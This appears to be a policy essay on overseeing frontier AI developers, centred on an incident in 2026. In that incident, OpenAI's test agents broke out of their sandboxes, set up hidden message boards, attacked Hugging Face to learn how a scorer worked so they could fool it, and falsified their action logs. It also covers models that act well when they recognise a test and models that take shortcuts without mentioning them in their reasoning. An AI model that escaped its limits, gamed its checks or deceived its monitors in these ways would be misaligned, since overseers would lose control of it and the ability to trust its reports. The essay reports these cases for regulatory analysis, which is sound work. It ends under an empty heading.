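# Overseeing frontier AI developers: technical opacity, weak incentives to comply, and the tools that answer them

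## The two problems and the rules now in force

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official practice that governs frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Statutes usually identify frontier developers by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training (commonly 10^26 arithmetic operations), and often reserve the strictest duties for companies above a certain revenue. Officials who oversee these developers face two problems. First, nobody, including the developers, understands the models well, and the models change every few months. Second, developers gain from spending less on safety than the public interest requires. Both problems were evident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

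### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. In early July OpenAI was testing its agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents try to break into software, and the results measure how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands. They worked on isolated virtual computers, which OpenAI intended to keep them from reaching the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached both, pooled their work, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, did the rest.

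Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion run entirely by AI agents, and that it did not know which model powered them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a separate alert flagged the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI staff following up on that alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

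There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out that service. Security staff took it offline, found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and closed the holes they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not realize that agents had been using it to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response, but in the longer technical report, published the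 same day, it wrote only that they could have done so.

OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. Two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on its premises with access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of those that joined had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

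The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July OpenAI had described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and breaking in to get the test answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding each other. But many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. Some agents also learnt to falsify the record of their own actions, and did so in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign of an intent to deceive people, but the falsified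 logs would also have misled a human reader.

This investigation supports only a limited judgement of OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates under study and could redact anything not already public. The agreed terms excluded whether its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether its planned repairs would help. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it does not address whether OpenAI was monitoring them properly.

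### What nobody could see

Technical opacity means the limits on what anyone, including the developer, can find out about what a model can do, what it will do, and why. It arises because programmers write a procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model does well on some measure, rather than writing the model's behaviour themselves. At first the measure is how well the model predicts the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rewards the results, and the procedure makes whatever the model did to get a high score more likely next time. A scorer that checks only the result cannot tell an honest route from a shortcut, so training reinforces shortcuts that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an old example, a boat-racing program learnt to circle and collect the same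 targets for ever instead of finishing the race. OpenAI later found that in one training run that contributed to the July research model, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the message boards have a similar origin, because it had trained models to share work with other agents through an approved tool and they carried the habit over to places where it had given them no such tool.

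OpenAI found these trends only in hindsight, by searching its training records with monitoring software that it had refined for the purpose once it knew what to look for. Even then the records were hard to read. METR's team had so much text to review that it gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had slanted its analysis.

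A model's behaviour also depends on its setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a tester who had examined the model only in that setting would have had little warning of what happened in July.

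### What the company had not paid for

Compliance is the work a company does to meet its legal duties. For a frontier developer, this can include following its own safety framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks, because some laws require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Corporate irresponsibility here means spending less on compliance and safety than the potential harm justifies, whether through choice, haste or neglect. The term does not imply bad faith.

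OpenAI can reasonably defend switching off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The test was meant to find out how capable the models were without those filters, and testers learn little about that from a model that refuses the task. But OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags trouble, which it ran on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. It conceded that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A monitor that alerts an engineer need not weaken the model under test, so the purpose of the test does not explain why the monitors were not running.

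OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have called in its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tools it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and the people who received a warning on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI's changes since then deal with both weaknesses. It now requires monitoring on all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also put its largest planned training run on hold, and reports significant cost and delay to its research. Some of these precautions were available before July, but OpenAI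 spent too little on them, either because someone decided against the expense or because nobody raised the matter.

Each problem makes the other worse. A penalty for careless testing deters a company only in proportion to the chance that the carelessness is discovered, and here that chance depended heavily on the victim. Had Hugging Face been less watchful, the attack might have gone on longer, and OpenAI would have had no public report to compare with its own logs. OpenAI might still have been identified eventually, because the name of one of its servers was in Hugging Face's evidence. California has since sued it over the incident. But a developer that monitors its models less has less information it could be made to disclose, and the models' opacity gives it an honest excuse for not knowing more.

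### An earlier account of the difficulty

Three years before the incident, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case in *Frontier AI Regulation* that much of the later debate started from. The 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities, such as evading human control, dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that these models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. Once a model is in wide use, it is difficult to prevent it from causing harm (the deployment safety problem). And models can proliferate, as others copy or reproduce them without the safeguards.

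The events of July 2026 match the first of these problems almost exactly. They fit the deployment problem less well, because the main model was still in the laboratory and was never going to be released, so a rule that took effect only on public release would not have covered it. On proliferation, OpenAI now expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did.

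All three challenges arise from the models themselves, so even a developer that cared only about public safety would face them. Anderljung and colleagues did not assume that developers were like that. They warned of "excessive negative externalities", harms that fall on people outside the company, and judged self-regulation unlikely to give enough protection. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and empower an authority to punish breaches. But they did not include the developer's incentive to underspend on safety among the challenges that begin their case for regulation. A regulator needs to treat it as one, because a rule can give officials full knowledge of a model and still leave its developer better off ignoring what they find.

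### The rules

They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested using a very large amount of training computation as a first way to identify the models. Legislators have largely followed that suggestion, but little law applied when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU AI Act had placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 was in force, but whether the break-in counted as a reportable incident depends on the statute's definition.

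Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. Most of its obligations fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a yearly independent audit.

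Congress has passed no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill for developers that train models above 10^26 operations, is still pending, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force. The White House has preferred agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* says only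 that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

| Rule | Date | Main effect on frontier developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model providers since 2 August 2026 | Commission can investigate, order corrections and fine up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Soares |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | Tam |
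| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Transparency, safety and reporting duties for large developers | Tam, Skadden |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Skadden, Davis Wright Tremaine |
| US federal government | Accord signed 29 September 2026; no statute | Voluntary controls, outside audits and board oversight | IANS, Tam |

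## What a regulator cannot see in a frontier model or company

All of these rules depend on officials finding out what a model can do, how its developer tested it, and whether staff acted on a warning. Officials may be unable to find out because nobody knows yet, because the developer knows and has not shared the answer, or because the answer they have is out of date. Each cause needs a different remedy. A disclosure order produces nothing useful if the company doesn't know the answer either, and a research grant is wasted on a question the company's staff have already settled. Out-of-date information calls for new measurements and for rules that officials can revise quickly.

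### What nobody knows

A developer can read every number inside its model but has difficulty saying what the numbers mean. As a model processes text, each of its many layers produces a long list of intermediate values, called activations, and no programmer assigned those values a meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the values represent and how they combine to produce an answer. They look for patterns that appear when the model processes a particular concept, then alter a pattern and check whether the output changes as they would expect if their explanation were right.

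*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, arrives at some of its answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas appeared inside the model before it answered Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it was using the pattern. But this explains only one step in one short question, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

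Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December 2026, explained that this had proved difficult and that the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text are making better progress, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use them, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A regulator who requires a full explanation of a model's behaviour is therefore asking for something that two of the leading teams no longer expect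 to produce soon. The developer will probably submit an explanation anyway, and it may read well despite being incomplete.

An explanation of how a model works can sound plausible and still be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard statistical methods detected a response. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collected similar results from AI research, where several popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks that had random settings and had learnt nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative. Officials can apply a simple form of that advice by asking whether the developer ran the same method on an untrained network, and what it found. Newer tools need checking too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits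 Updates*, describe improvements to a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Their changes mostly discard noisy data and filter out spurious words, and they asked colleagues to treat the work as preliminary.

Interpretability is better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by Henry (2026) in *Whatever the Odds*, was optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of ends its developer did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little". The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports his caution. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal pattern for that recognition, they measured a rate of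 roughly 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. The 8% is uncertain too, because the researchers had removed the recognition only in part, but it was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable.

Most monitoring of agents relies on the reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language before it acts, which is simpler to work with than activations. But training can change that reasoning without changing what the model does.

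Penalising a model's written reasoning can lead it to take shortcuts without mentioning them, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised attempts for shortcuts only when the model discussed them in its reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had greatly improved. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

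Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its working, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's results for the finished Argon model, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *Gemini 4 Argon*, are somewhat reassuring. The model's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often get past a monitor when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A monitor should therefore be most dependable on hard tasks, at least until models get better at silent reasoning.

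Reporting requirements cannot fill gaps of this kind. Officials can pay for research, and they can stop developers from destroying existing evidence, for instance by training against a model's written reasoning. Where gaps remain, officials have to leave a safety margin for what the tools may have missed.

### What only the company knows

A developer's files already contain much of the information that officials lack, including its unreleased models, the results of its internal tests, the changes it made in training, and the methods it guards as trade secrets. Outsiders know about Google's misplaced penalty because Google chose to publish it.

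The largest gaps concern models that a developer uses only internally. Outsiders can learn about a released model from customer complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models produce no such evidence, so regulators cannot independently learn that one exists or what it can do. Internal models may also be riskier than released ones, because developers often run them without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and may let them edit company code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of visibility with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing starts. They also note that regulators need information to know where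 to look, but often only regulation could compel a company to provide it.

In November 2026, a METR report gave the public an unusually good look at the gap between internal and released models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the report, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), all three are better than any model the public has seen. So when the report came out, Anthropic had already had better models than the public for up to four months.

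The lag also hid a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are counted. An official who carefully tracked released models could still have missed it.

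That conclusion would have mattered because Anthropic has committed to extra precautions, including tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company reported that its models had not reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress in October had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged that Anthropic had reached the point at which its commitment applies.

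Readers cannot check the estimate themselves, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms help, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that company policy decides what access groups like METR get.

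Anthropic made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and evidence about how a company speeds up its research may well help a less careful rival do the same. This is a good reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from officials who are bound to secrecy. When a company tells officials that information is a trade secret, they at least learn that it exists.

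Even long voluntary reports contain only what the developer chooses to disclose. Anthropic's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) discusses in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Companies also choose to disclose different things, which makes their reports hard to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks and proposes that the law require developers to publish such indicators. The technology writer Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. A legal duty to report would help most if developers had to do so without being asked, since officials cannot request test results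 for a model they do not know exists.

### What was true last quarter

Even a complete and honest disclosure goes out of date, and METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how fast. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, t:

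chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

The numbers a and b come from the model's results. The chance of success is one half when b·log₂ t equals a, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). A horizon of 27 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for that long, and the model may finish the tasks much faster.

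*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest figures. Models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The leading model in March 2025 reached about one hour on the older set.

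New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the vote. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months. Models will then be able to handle tasks roughly thirty times as long when the act takes effect as when legislators passed it.

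Periodic reports also go out of date. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both provide for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and a yearly review of the developer's safety framework. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete multiplies by about 1.8 in a quarter and by ten in a year. Neither act defines which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports.

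The 3.6-month doubling time depends on human times for long tasks, which are expensive to measure because skilled people must be paid to do the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An individual model's horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same holds for the 3.6 months, the thirtyfold figure could lie between about 23 and 47. The analyst could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

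Naam's more basic objection is that tasks with a clear right answer overstate the models' ability, because real work is messier. OpenAI's internal results support him on the level of ability. In October its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, which is far short of a 27-hour horizon. The results support him less on the trend, since the same two rates were 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair of rates, and treating every task as if it fell in the middle of its band, gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two in October, a doubling about every five months. A curve fitted to two points is very crude, and Naam finds slower growth when he requires 80% success. Still, a five-month doubling would mean twelvefold growth over the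 RAISE Act's 18 months, and even the seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025 would mean sixfold growth.

METR also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Software tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to score, and models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The remaining uncertainty is about work that needs judgement, where a person has to mark each answer and markers may disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are reassuring for now, but they come from small, slow exercises that a regulator could not easily repeat every quarter.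 The time horizon also does not measure danger directly. A model that can do tasks thirty times as long is not thirty times as harmful, though it does become capable of long jobs with many steps, such as breaking into a company's systems.

Legal scholars call the law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two reasons for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). Legislators write statutes as if current technology will stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt.

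Marchant's diagnosis encourages legislators to act sooner, but speed alone would not solve the problem, because they would know less about what they were regulating. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. For example, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and by the time people understood the more serious problems, they had built their towns and jobs around driving. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse and watching closely for signs of error. For frontier AI, this favours statutes that fix the main duties and let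 an agency update the technical details, although an agency with that much discretion is also a more attractive target for lobbying.

The dilemma only partly fits frontier AI, because companies already know some of what regulators don't know early on and keep it secret. Anthropic knew about the acceleration in its research before the public did. A legislator who blamed the whole gap in knowledge on the technology being new might wait for the science to mature, when demanding the company's test scores would have closed part of that gap immediately.

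### Telling the causes apart

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause, because different kinds of problem need different responses. The causes are a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to do what everyone agrees on. Officials who are missing a piece of information can similarly diagnose why by asking these questions in order.

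1. Could the developer's staff answer today if the law required it? If so, the company has the information and officials should demand it. A claim of trade secrecy counts as a yes.
2. If the staff could not answer, does a method exist that would let them? Another developer may already publish the figure, as OpenAI does with its agents' success rates. In that case the company has not looked, and officials should order it to. The monitors that were not running during OpenAI's July tests belong here. A developer may describe a gap like this as a limit of the science when it is a limit of the budget.
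3. If no reliable method exists, nobody knows. Officials should ask for the raw evidence and for any checks against an untrained network, and give little weight to a finding that nothing is wrong. They then have to decide how much risk to accept without the answer.
4. When did anyone last measure this, and on which model? Officials should ask this even when they already have an answer. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a test from six months ago describes models with about a third of today's time horizon. If the company has since begun using a stronger model internally, even last month's test may be out of date.
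5. Does the gap have more than one cause? Suppose a developer reports that its monitors found almost no shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Nobody can yet guarantee that the reasoning is complete. But the developer can find out whether it ever penalised the model for what it wrote there, and officials should get that answer before they rely on the monitors.

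## Why developers spend too little on compliance

In July, OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on the tests that went wrong. Economists have a standard explanation for decisions like this. A company pays the whole cost of a precaution but receives only part of the benefit, so it has an incentive to spend too little even if everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

### The developer's own calculation

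Economists who study accidents start with efficient care, the level of care that is best for society as a whole. The expected harm from an accident is the harm it would cause multiplied by its probability. Care is efficient when one more dollar spent on it would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. Beyond that point, extra precautions cost more than the expected harm they prevent, so efficient care is less than the most care possible.

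Example Lab is an invented developer with revenue of $40 billion a year. It is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A month of proper testing would cut that chance to 0.4%, but it would cost $350 million, including $300 million from the delay. If the accident happened, Example Lab would bear $10 billion of the harm through damages and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining $90 billion.

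Testing lowers the chance of the accident by 0.6 percentage points. For society, this is worth 0.6% of $100 billion, or $600 million, which is $250 million more than the testing costs. For Example Lab, it is worth 0.6% of $10 billion, or $60 million, so the company would lose $290 million by testing. If it considers only its own finances, it will skip the test, even if its managers agree with all these figures. Further testing can cost society more than it saves. If a second month cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, it would prevent $200 million in expected harm but cost another $350 million.

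The same reasoning works with any figures. Suppose a test costs C and lowers the chance of an accident by d. The accident would do harm H, and the company would bear a share s of that harm.

Society wants the test if d × H > C.

The company pays for it if s × d × H > C.

With Example Lab's figures, a test is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance by more than 0.35 percentage points. The company will pay only for a test that lowers it by more than 3.5 points, which is impossible because the chance starts at 1%. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

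| Change to the example | Expected saving to Example Lab | Cost to Example Lab | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $350 million | No |
| Testing removes the risk completely | $100 million | $350 million | No |
| Testing causes no delay | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The company would bear $60 billion of the harm | $360 million | $350 million | Yes, narrowly |
| The company would bear all the harm but thinks the accident a tenth as likely | $60 million | $350 million | No |

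The delay matters most, because Example Lab would spend $50 million to save $60 million, but the $10 million difference would cover only one day's delay. A company in this position does whatever testing it can fit in before the release date, so an official should expect hurried tests more often than no tests.

The $300 million may overstate or understate what the delay costs society. If customers buy from a rival for a month, the rival gains much of what Example Lab loses. If they go without, they may lose more than the price they would have paid. But the test would still be worthwhile unless a month's delay cost society more than $550 million.

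Fines and damages raise the loss that the company expects to bear, which would have to rise from $10 billion to about $58 billion before testing paid for itself. They cannot solve the problem shown in the last row of the table. Nobody can measure a 1% chance of a catastrophe, or how far a month of testing would reduce it. A developer that believes the test lowers the chance by only 0.2 points can say in good faith that it would be a waste of money for everyone, and officials will struggle to prove otherwise.

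The calculation also assumes that the company cares only about money. Many people who run or work at these companies care about other things too, and some may choose to test even when it loses money. They then have to justify the loss to investors and keep up with rivals who did not test.

### What is particular to this industry

Frontier developers, like polluting factories, have an incentive to spend too little on preventing harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists further distortions that affect frontier developers. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and was looking for problems that insurers could help correct, so he had some professional interest in finding them. His list relies mostly on economic theory. The evidence from other industries is thin, and studies disagree on whether competition leads companies to spend less on controlling pollution.

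Liability deters a company less than intended if the company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Trout had argued in earlier work that this was the industry's main distortion, but he later concluded, to his surprise, that other pressures mattered more. He asked which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many of the startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it by raising more money if their investors stayed calm. He then imagined that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently.

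That argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, especially since Anthropic has gone public and can raise money more easily, but less so for a $100 billion one. If a court made Example Lab pay for all $100 billion of harm, instead of the $10 billion it expects to bear, it would owe two and a half years' revenue. Inability to pay still matters for small developers and for the very worst accidents, but even a company with ample money would have a reason to hurry.

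One reason developers spend too little on compliance is the race for market share. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expected a huge market and a large share of it for OpenAI. A month's delay can cost a developer more than a month's sales, because customers who leave may not come back. The race also affects which safety problems developers work on. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so fixing this gives a developer an advantage, but preventing a catastrophe that may never happen wins few customers.

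Trout supports this with press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran some of them only after release, as one would expect when delay is costly. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question gave everyday harms such as bias as examples, about the same share chose one of those two answers, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey is weak evidence for this because it measures researchers' opinions rather than company spending.

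Startups that lose money have a further reason to hurry. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail because of poor profits or because it causes an accident. If poor profits are the greater danger, the company takes even less care than one that is careless only because it could not pay for the harm, but if an accident is the greater danger, it may take too much care. A startup that depends on its next round of investment probably worries more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

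Safety research also benefits rivals. A developer that finds a better way to detect deception in models pays for all the research, and its competitors can use the published result for very little. The research costs the same whether the developer has 10% of the market or 50%, so the return on it falls as more companies share the market. Trout expects the shortfall in spending to be worst for exploratory work, because refinements to existing training methods often improve the product too. A developer could capture more of the benefit by keeping its findings secret, but everyone else would be less safe.

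Developers share a reputation, so an accident at one can hurt the others. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, regulators and the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry. The operators realised that the least careful of them could ruin the rest, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. The operators also set it up only after the accident, although the law had made them share the costs of one another's accidents since 1975. Companies that know they share a risk may therefore still wait for a disaster before they act.

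Even well-intentioned developers would need to coordinate. Suppose ten developers each decide separately whether a dangerous type of model is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%, and that chance rises with the number of developers. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

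Trout is less certain about bailouts. A developer may take less care if it expects the government to rescue an industry that officials regard as vital to the economy and national security. Besides cash, emergency services, relief for victims and favourable contracts can shift the cost to taxpayers. But Trout found little such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. He also points out that a government under pressure to punish the industry is less likely to rescue it, so a developer that expects a backlash cannot reasonably expect a bailout as well.

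The last distortion is overconfidence. Research finds that entrepreneurs in general are unusually optimistic and willing to take risks, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. It would soon correct its estimate if accidents were frequent, but a rare accident may not happen until it is too late. Leaders of AI companies don't fit this description well, because several have warned publicly of catastrophe. Trout himself cites a 2023 estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that put the chance at 10% to 25%. If these leaders are overconfident, it is probably about their ability to manage the danger better than their rivals would.

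### What developers have done

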